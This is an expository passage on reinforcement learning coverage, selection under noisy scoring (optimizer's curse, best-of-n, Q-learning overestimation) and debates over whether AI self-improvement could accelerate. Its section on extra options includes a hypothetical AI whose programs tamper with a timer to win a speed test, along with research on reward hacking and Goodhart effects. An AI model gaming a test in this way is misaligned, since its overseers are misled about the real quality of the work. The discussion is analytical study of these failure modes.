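Researchers call this head start coverage, which means how much probability a pretrained model gives to good responses before reinforcement learning starts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by dividing the probability that the ideal trained model would give a response by the probability that the original model gives it. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient. If the ideal model gives the right answer 50% of the time and the original gives it one time in a trillion, the coefficient is 500 billion. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses someone would have to draw from the original model to get a good one, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

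The effect of poor coverage depends on which resource is scarce. Generating responses takes computing power, while testing them may take human judgment or a slow proof checker. Foster and colleagues show that the number of tests can stay low even without good coverage. An earlier algorithm achieves this by searching for informative responses, but nobody knows how to run it in a reasonable time.

Keeping the computation manageable requires good coverage. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm of the type they study must either test at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model from the original. Their proof uses a problem with one hidden good response. The algorithm can either guess at random which changes to the model would make that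 response likely or keep sampling from the original model until the response appears. The number of tries the first approach needs grows exponentially with the number of adjustable features.

The SpannerSampling algorithm generates many responses but tests only those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already tested. It can make up for poor coverage by generating more responses without testing many more of them. The theory describes a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer, so it doesn't prove that every real system faces the same limit.

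The limit is also much weaker when a system can return to a half-finished response and explore from there. Under an additional assumption, Foster and colleagues show that coverage of single tokens then matters instead of coverage of whole responses. In the task with 12 decisions, even a blind agent would need at most 120 tries if it learned after each decision whether it had chosen correctly.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage directly. They rewarded models only for producing a particular line about a box of chocolates. They left some models unmodified and trained others beforehand to produce the line more often.

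| Model | Preparation | Produced the line before | Produced the line after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Trained on the line | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained on the line | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Trained on the line | 28.75% | 99.6% |
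| Qwen3-8B | Trained on the line | 42.8% | 100% |

The largest model in the table failed completely without preparation and succeeded completely with it, so coverage mattered more than size. The researchers also trained a copy of each model to avoid the line, and all four copies started and remained at 0.00%.

The rates in the middle of the table show why a small difference in coverage can decide the outcome. In a batch of 64 attempts, a model with a 3.52% hit rate succeeds about twice on average, while one with a 0.48% hit rate has no successes in about three out of four batches. Each success makes the next more likely, so an early lead grows quickly. The researchers describe Qwen3-1.7B as having failed entirely, but its hit rate rose from 0.48% to 10.0% and might have kept rising with more training.

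More detailed feedback can partly make up for trying only a small share of the possible actions. Clay and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only a correct final answer earned a reward, and to 92.2% when another language model gave it partial credit for each of five steps toward the solution. This is strong evidence that detailed feedback helps, but it comes from a single problem whose solution the researchers already knew. For an unsolved problem, somebody would first have to work out which intermediate steps deserve credit.

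### Fewer and larger decisions

In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Apple (2025) study how mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, can make a model's decisions more manageable. In their analysis, good mid-training narrows the model's options to a small set of useful actions, which gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, and reduces the number of decisions between the start of a task and its reward. Narrowing the set too much can remove good actions, while leaving it too large slows later learning.

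The RA3 method works with action abstractions, which are higher-level choices that each govern a stretch of tokens. In programming, such a choice might be to sort a list before searching it. RA3 discovers these abstractions in its training data and then trains the model on data that includes them. On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, this raised average scores by 8 points over the original model and by 4 points over ordinary training to predict the next token. Reinforcement learning after this training was also faster and reached higher scores on four sets of programming tasks.

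Abstractions seem to help more by reducing the number of choices behind each reward than by reducing the number of possible combinations. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens as 50 stretches, choosing each from 1,000 abstractions, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ combinations instead of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is still too many to search exhaustively. But the final reward would depend on 50 choices instead of 1,000, so it would be easier to work out which ones were good. In the grid experiment, the agent likewise learned better when choosing among a million long plans than between two single steps.

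### Does reinforcement learning find new behavior?

If pass-or-fail training can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, it may never take the model beyond its original abilities. Many researchers hold that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens language models, making them produce reliably what they could already produce sometimes. Others argue that it can teach new behavior under the right conditions.

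Both sides rely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that trained models outperform their original versions when each gets one attempt, but that the original models catch up when each gets many. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked this change during training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy with one attempt rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 training steps and kept declining.

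An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 26%. With 256 attempts, it almost always solves the easy problem and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one. After training, it solves the easy problem 95% of the time and the hard one 0.01% of the time. Its average accuracy rises to about 48%, but its chance of solving the hard problem in 256 attempts drops to 2.5%.

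Nguyen and colleagues explain the decline similarly. The model learns from its own attempts, so most of the successes that training reinforces come from problems it already solves often. Reinforcing them also changes its answers to other problems, making some rare correct solutions rarer. Across checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions went with larger drops in pass@k.

Experiments with random rewards are further evidence of sharpening. Clay and colleagues found that a Qwen model specialized in mathematics improved on mathematics tests after training on 100 problems with rewards unrelated to its answers. Since these rewards contained no information about which answers were right, the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. The same kind of training lowered the score of OLMo 3, which had a weaker background in mathematics, from 86% to about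 32% on a test of grade-school mathematics.

Clay and colleagues argue that models can learn behavior with almost no initial probability if the reward is detailed enough. In the AIME experiment, partial credit led the model to combine reasoning steps into valid solutions that differed from the one the researchers had used to prepare another copy of the model. But the model already succeeded 3.9% of the time before this training, which isn't close to zero. A copy that the researchers had trained to avoid the correct answer learned many of the intermediate steps but never gave the right final answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that partial credit can greatly increase a low success rate, but weaker evidence that it can create a missing ability.

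Rewarding variety may also extend what a model can do. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* describes a training method that adds a bonus for responses whose internal representations differ from those of the model's other responses. On 2024 AIME problems, a model trained this way did as well in 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did in 256. The bonus also prevented the usual decline in pass@k for large k, and the trained model gave responses that the original model would have been much less likely to produce. Nguyen and colleagues improved pass@k by concentrating training on problems that the model rarely solved while preserving its earlier behavior. These results show that reinforcement learning does not always cause the decline.

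Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly fail in 256 attempts, and an observer may conclude that it lacks the ability. If training then raises the success rate to one in two, this still counts as sharpening under a strict definition, but the average number of attempts needed falls from 100,000 to two. For anyone who has to pay for tests, that may determine whether the ability is usable at all. A solution can also combine familiar steps in a way so unlikely that the original model would never have produced it in practice.

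The results are consistent with each other if the outcome depends on the training method. Pass-or-fail rewards strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and can suppress its rarer successes. Partial credit and bonuses for variety let it build on attempts that a pass-or-fail reward would ignore. The Qwen and Llama models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results don't show how much new behavior the largest models can learn from longer and more varied training.

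## Do more options help when the scoring is unreliable?

More options usually help even when the scores are unreliable. If the errors are random and moderate, the winner among many candidates is more overrated than the winner among a few, but it is also better. Extra options hurt when extreme errors are more common than extreme values, or when a few options score well by exploiting flaws in the test. They can also hurt when the agent spreads a fixed amount of testing over all of them.

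### The optimizer's curse

An option may score highest because it is good, because luck inflated its score, or both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the highest-scoring option is therefore, on average, worth less than its score. This is true even when the scoring is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero for each option.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let the highest-scoring option have score S and true value V, and let the option that is truly best have score s and true value v. Then

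S − V ≥ S − v ≥ s − v.

The first step holds because V cannot exceed v, and the second because s cannot exceed S. Because the scores are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the average of S − V cannot be negative. That average is positive whenever chance can change which option scores highest.

Suppose that all the options are worth the same and that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. Smith and Winkler calculated that the highest score exceeds the option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. With 30 options, the gap is about 2 standard deviations.

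The gap is smaller when one option is clearly better. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. With values three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07. The results come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected a simulation error that had made the curse look much weaker in such cases. The gap also shrinks when the options share errors. If an engineer overestimates how much oil is in a field, every plan for developing the field looks too good, but the ranking may still be right.

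### Disappointed but better off

Extra options can improve the agent's choice only if some options are worth more than others. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scoring errors are independent of them and have the same distribution. Half of the variation in the scores then comes from true value and half from error, so an option with score S is worth S/2 on average.

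| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the number of candidates rises from 10 to 1,000, the disappointment grows from 1.09 to 2.29, but the true value of the choice grows by the same amount. Still, because of the scoring errors, choosing from 1,000 candidates is only about as good as choosing from 56 with perfect scores.

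Drawing more candidates from the same distribution raises the winning score. This lowers the average true value of the chosen option only if options with extremely high scores have lower true values, on average, than options with moderately high scores.

Overestimates also hurt a chooser who pays according to the score. In auctions, bidders who overestimate an item's value tend to win it and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which a jar worth $8.00 sold for an average of $10.01. In other experiments in that review, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. An agent that only has to pick an option loses nothing by overestimating it, unless it budgets for the predicted result.

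### When extra options do harm

Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of a large search. Suppose the true values are normal, as before, but the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x². Among 10,000 candidates, the best true value is about 4, while the largest error is typically around 100. The highest-scoring candidate is then almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to the average of all the candidates, which is what the agent could expect from picking at random. If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, very high scores mostly reflect high true values, and a large search is worthwhile.

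*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model is trained to score highly on a model of human preferences. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed, relaxing this penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, then even with the penalty, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that the errors in future sources of reward may not be.

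If some options break the test, a large search can be harmful rather than just useless. Suppose an AI system writes programs and a test scores them on speed. One program in ten is good and scores 10. One in a thousand is worthless but scores 100 because it tampers with the timer. The rest are worthless and score 0.

| Programs tested | Chance that the winner is good | Chance that the winner is a cheat |
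|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 44 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | over 99.99% |

An agent that keeps the highest-scoring program does best when it tests 44, and it then picks a good one 95% of the time. An agent that accepts the first program to score at least 10 picks a good one 99% of the time and tests only about ten on average. It does better because good programs are 100 times as common as cheats, and a cheat's higher score doesn't help it get accepted. But this advantage depends on how common good programs are. If only one program in 100,000 were good, the second agent would accept a cheat 99% of the time.

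Even when errors are well-behaved, having more options can lead to a worse choice if each one is tested less. Suppose an agent can run 100 tests, the candidates' true values have a variance of 1, and the error in a single test has a variance of 10. If the agent tests ten candidates ten times each, its choice is worth 1.09 on average. If it tests 100 candidates once each, its choice is worth 0.76. The agent could avoid this loss by ignoring 90 of the candidates. With a larger test budget, it could instead test all of them briefly and use the remaining tests on the most promising.

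### Q-learning and the inflated maximum

Q-learning has the same bias, because each update uses the maximum of several estimated values, which tends to be too high. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With m equally good actions, the maximum is too high by an average of ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). That is a third of ε with two actions, 82% with ten and 98% with 100. The bias levels off because no error can exceed ε, but with normally distributed errors it keeps growing as actions are added, though more and more slowly.

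The inflation also spreads because the system uses one inflated estimate to calculate the next. If each step of delay reduces a reward to 95% of its value, a constant bias in the maximum can accumulate into an error 19 times as large in the estimates.

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated this with roulette. The system could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action, one version of Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. A version with a different step size still valued them at more than $9. Either system would have kept gambling, although walking away was the best action.

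Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, which learn from separate experiences. To update A, the system finds the action that looks best according to A but uses B's estimate of its value:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)],

where a* is the action with the highest Q_A in situation s′. The luck that made a* look good in A does not affect B. In the roulette game, this method approached the correct values much faster. Its estimates can be too low instead, because B gives a fair value for the action that A picked, and A may not have picked the best one.

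Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that had learned to play Atari video games. In two games where the overestimates became extreme, DQN's scores dropped as the overestimation began. The harm came from overestimating some actions more than others, since overestimating them all equally would have done no damage. Their version, Double DQN, had more accurate estimates and scored much higher on several games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two sets of estimates that update each other, as in the original method. It overestimated less than Double DQN and did better overall across 57 Atari games.

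Q-learning and Double Q-learning can both become less accurate with more actions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested them on between 20 and 80 equally good actions with very noisy rewards. As actions were added, Q-learning's estimates rose further above the true value and Double Q-learning's fell further below it. This may be partly because each action was tried fewer times, since the number of steps stayed at 10,000, an average of 500 per action with 20 actions and 125 with 80. Double Q-learning's underestimates are surprising because van Hasselt proved that its way of estimating a maximum has no bias when all the options are equally good. One possible explanation is that the system returns more often to actions that look good, so it rarely corrects an estimate that is too low.

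Li and colleagues propose a compromise that uses one set of estimates to pick the K best-looking actions, then takes the other set's highest value among them. Setting K to 1 gives Double Q-learning, and a larger K pushes the estimates upward, so the designer can look for a K at which the two biases cancel.

### Picking the best of many answers

The same problem arises in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A reward model is a network trained to predict how good people would find an answer, so its score is a proxy for their judgment.

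In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as n grows. Measuring true quality would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy models on its preferences. As n increased, the gold score of the answers the proxies chose first rose and then fell. The gold model only approximates human judgment, but this design let them see the proxy scores diverge from the gold scores.

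Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall mathematically. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with quality measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss compared with a good reference policy is at most about

C/n + ε√n.

Here C measures how poorly the model covers good answers, and ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the model's own answers. The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because the typical error can be small even when the error on rare answers is large. If one answer in n is overrated by ε√n and the rest are scored correctly, the typical error is ε, but n draws will probably include the overrated answer. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about 160 answers and rises to 0.33 by 1,000. This is a worst-case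 guarantee, so a particular system may do much better, but Huang and colleagues also prove that in some problems the loss itself grows like ε√n.

For questions with a right answer, the outcome depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normally distributed, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With a few samples, the higher average wins and accuracy improves. With enough samples, the wider spread wins and accuracy falls toward zero. The turning point is roughly

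n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose the mean scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, the turning point comes at about 7 samples. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 270,000. A developer whose estimates are slightly wrong could therefore misjudge the safe number of samples by a factor of a thousand. The normal distribution has light tails, so even reward models that pass the test by Kwa and colleagues can cause a large search to select wrong answers.

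Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern by using six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of answers to choose from grew, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, and in others it kept rising slowly or leveled off.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that as n grows in best-of-n, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The theorem is meant to cover any true reward with a finite range, which is too broad. If quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases, it can do the same as n grows. The theorem does hold when quality has a single peak as the score increases, and a developer can then look for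 the best n by checking a sample of answers against a better judge.

In one experiment, the proxy was correct for 95% of answers but ranked the top 5% in the wrong order. With 50 draws, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in that top 5%, so best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring answer, nearly always chooses from the misranked group. Soft best-of-n instead picks at random, giving higher-scoring answers a higher probability, so the top-scoring answer isn't always selected. From about 50 samples on, its true rewards were 10% higher than those of best-of-n.

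Huang and colleagues' alternative limits how much any answer can gain from its score. It weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a cutoff, gives no weight to answers below the cutoff, and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Because the weights have a ceiling, a very rare answer remains unlikely however high its score is. The method's guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples, n, grows. On grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy held up with more samples, while ordinary best-of-n became less accurate. Quantilizers limit selection in a similar way by picking at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

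Yano and colleagues instead stop sampling early. After at least 32 answers, their program sorts the scores into a high group and a low group, treats these as the right and wrong answers, and estimates the turning point. It stops if the low scores vary more than the high ones and the turning point has passed. With one reward model that was especially prone to the problem, this raised accuracy and saved computation on questions where more samples would have lowered accuracy. It did not raise accuracy where more samples kept helping, and it could fail badly if a reward model scored wrong answers higher on average.

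### Discount the score, test again or select less

Smith and Winkler recommend discounting each score by combining it with what was known beforehand, then choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate. In the example where values and errors vary equally, this means halving every score. If the assumptions are right, the agent is no longer disappointed on average. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply the idea to online experiments at Meta, which tend to overestimate the effects of the product changes the company launches. Their corrected estimates were less biased than those of existing methods.

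Halving every score improves the forecast but not the choice, because the ranking stays the same. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction for estimating a winner's value differs from the best one for choosing well. Discounting changes the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, gives the example of one box accurately labeled as holding 50 coins and nine boxes with very unreliable labels. The highest of the nine labels was 60, but all nine boxes held 45 coins, so discounting the unreliable labels enough would have led to the better box.

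A fixed standard for raw scores has the same weakness. Suppose two groups of candidates have equally good true values, with a standard deviation of 1, but the scores have errors of 0.5 in one group and 2 in the other. A satisficer that accepts any score above 2 accepts 4% of the first group, with an average true value of 1.96, and 19% of the second, with an average of 0.64. *Decision System Engineering* describes this effect in hiring and notes that it reverses when an employer discounts scores properly.

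Discounting fails when the agent doesn't know what kind of errors to expect. Halving the scores in the programming example would still leave the cheats ahead of the good programs, 50 to 5. The agent could reject the cheats only if it already suspected that a score of 100 was too high to be genuine.

Better testing can help without such knowledge. With normal errors, testing 1,000 candidates twice and averaging the results gives a choice worth 2.65, which would otherwise take more than 6,000 candidates tested once. Retesting only the leading candidates takes even less work. If the second result isn't used to pick the winner, as in Double Q-learning, it also gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's value. But the second test must have different flaws from the first, because a program that scores well by tampering with a timer will do so again if both tests use that timer. For this reason,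 some developers average the scores of several reward models, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The paper's own method lowers the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model, because its scores for them are the least reliable.

Most of these remedies are not satisficing. An agent that discounts its scores or tests more carefully still picks the option with the highest estimate. Best-of-n with a smaller n still maximizes, but over a shorter list, and Yano and colleagues' early stopping returns the highest-scoring answer found so far. Soft best-of-n and Huang and colleagues' method limit selection by adding randomness. But the agent that took the first program to score 10 was satisficing.

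Ben-Haim proposes a hybrid of satisficing and maximizing for agents that know roughly how uncertain each score is but have no probabilities. The agent sets a required value, then maximizes its margin of safety by picking the option whose score could be wrong by the largest multiple of its uncertainty and still meet the requirement. If the requirement is 45, a score of 50 with an uncertainty of 2 has a margin of 2.5, while a score of 60 with an uncertainty of 20 has a margin of only 0.75, so the agent picks the first option.

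The curse also affects satisficers. In the example with equally large values and errors, the options that score above 2 are worth only 1.32 on average. To get an option with an expected value of at least 2, a satisficer must require a score of at least 4, which about one candidate in 430 achieves.

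## Would a huge space of possible designs slow an intelligence explosion?

A huge space of possible designs prevents AI progress from accelerating only if good designs become harder to find faster than AI systems become better at finding them. Most estimates from past research suggest that the systems would improve faster. But those estimates come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, and the outcome is uncertain if computing power stays fixed.

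### Good's argument and the objection from search

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. In this argument, Good did not specify how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design.

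*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents the objection from search as one of several positions in the debate. The objection is that most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy improvements run out quickly, so each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself then gets a return of only log(w), and reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. For example, a million units of work return 13.8 units, and adding those to the original million raises the return by about 0.00001.

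Yudkowsky describes a counterargument from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more searching, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Evolution tries out changes blindly in an enormous space of possible genomes, so a vast space does not by itself stop further gains. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and brains may be a poor guide to software.

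### Is designing AI like playing chess?

On the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, the computer scientist Edward Felten used computer chess to illustrate diminishing returns. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially from the 1980s on, but the programs' ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time.

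If designing AI is like chess, an exponential rise in the designer's intelligence brings only a linear improvement in its designs. Felten models this by making the growth rate of intelligence I proportional to log I. Over time T, intelligence then grows like T log T, barely faster than linearly. He finds this very plausible but says nobody can be sure.

The straight line in chess depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in strength. The growth implied by Felten's equation also depends on the scale. If intelligence grows like T log T on a scale like Elo, it grows roughly like Tᵀ on a scale like strength,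 which is faster than exponential.

The chess record therefore can't settle the matter until someone specifies which scale measures an AI system's usefulness as a researcher. It also contains no feedback loop of the kind Good described, because engineers and chipmakers made the improvements rather than the chess programs themselves.

### Naam's calculation

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam compares designing a mind to modeling molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but modeling molecules is still hard because even the fastest approximate methods require computation that grows with the square of the problem's size (N²). If designing a mind is like this, Naam calculates, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and later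 gains would keep shrinking, so all these gains together would only double the first AI's intelligence.

In this calculation, each machine's advantage over its designer is the square root of the previous machine's advantage: 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09. The ceiling appears because each machine gets one fixed turn at designing. Suppose instead that the AI keeps working, that its speed is proportional to its intelligence, and that reaching level N takes N² units of work in total. An AI at level 20 works twice as fast as one at level 10, but its next step up takes about twice as much work, so intelligence rises at a steady rate without hitting a ceiling or exploding.

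Naam's main conclusion therefore still holds after the correction. For growth to accelerate on a fixed set of computers, the total work needed to reach a given level would have to rise less than proportionally with that level. We can't infer from the example of chemistry whether AI research meets this condition.

Naam also cites Intel as a real feedback loop. It uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next generation. The time per doubling stayed roughly constant. This example shows that feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, but Intel's engineers did not double in number or ability with each generation of chips. In a reply to Naam, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the whole question to estimating the number of alien civilizations, which depends on a series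 of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### Does computational complexity stand in the way?

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern breaks the argument that complexity limits AI into a series of premises and disputes each one. According to the argument, intelligent agents face problems from difficult complexity classes, which they can solve only at small sizes. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so it earns only slightly larger rewards and has little effect in the long run.

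Complexity results usually describe the worst case, and typical cases can be far easier. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem that becomes infeasible in the worst case, but researchers have found the best route through as many as 85,900 cities. This reply succeeds because Felten and Naam give only analogies for their claim that designing AI is hard in the relevant sense, and neither shows that AI researchers face the worst case.

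An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. Researchers found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, while closing the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computation. This reply also succeeds, because self-improvement requires only a better design at each step, not the best possible one, though it does not show that better designs are easy to find.

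Gwern's point about constant factors only partly succeeds. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one works a thousand times faster, thanks to better code or specialized chips. The faster agent can handle problems about 32 times as large if the work grows with the square of the problem's size, but only ten units larger if the work doubles with each added unit of size. Either way, a one-time speedup gives a single jump and doesn't make later progress accelerate.

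A follow-up post by Naam keeps computing power fixed, and Gwern objects that a capable AI could acquire more. More computing power would raise any ceiling, but building chips and data centers takes time, so the objection is also a weak reply to someone who expects progress to be slow.

Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was 2882, and the best chess program of 2016 had a rating of 3358, which gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8% of best-of-five matches. Similarly, human brains have only about 113 times as many neurons as cat brains, but humans have transformed the planet. These examples show that an AI with a modest lead could matter a great deal, but not how quickly its lead would grow.

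Gwern holds that any one of these objections defeats the argument. That is true of the argument as reconstructed, because its conclusion is that AI will have small effects. But someone can accept every objection and still expect AI progress to slow as easy improvements run out. Testing that view requires data on how quickly research gets harder.

### An equation for research that feeds on itself

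To model this, researchers have borrowed an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study economic growth:

dA/dt = d × Lᵐ × A¹⁻ᵇ.

Here, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of a given computer. L is the amount of research labor, and d is a constant. The exponent m is the return to parallel effort. If m is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If m is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

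With a constant number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down whenever b is above zero. AI researchers change this because better software adds to the workforce. On a fixed stock of computers C, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = d × Cᵐ × Aᵐ⁻ᵇ.

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵐ⁻ᵇ. Growth accelerates if m is greater than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if m is smaller. Ord notes that, with A defined this way, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, because the individual researchers never become more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

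The number of possible designs does not appear in the equation. A billion more worthless designs would matter only if AI systems proposed them often enough to lower the hit rate. A constant reduction in the hit rate would lower d and slow progress from the start, while one that grew as the software improved would raise b.

Authors use the letter r for different quantities. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the notation above, this is m/b when m is 1. Ord's r is the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + m − b. Both exceed 1 exactly when m exceeds b, but they otherwise differ. The table assumes that m is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

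| b | r as Eth and Davidson define it | r as Ord defines it | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 200% | 13 times the starting level after a year |
| 1.43 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 135% | 46 times after a year |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 4,096 times after a year |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.29 | 82% | infinite after 5.6 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 71% | infinite after 3.4 months |

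The top row is Naam's case, in which difficulty grows with the square of the level and progress follows a straight line. Physical limits or some other obstacle would intervene before progress became infinite, so the infinities are not forecasts. The second row shows that progress can be fast even while it slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that the progress in this row would bring about a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year, which they considered roughly similar to the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025 from all sources, including better chips and higher spending.

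### Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find

Eth and Davidson estimate their r by comparing how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew. Most of the figures come from the research group Epoch.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and allocation | 1.1 |
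| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

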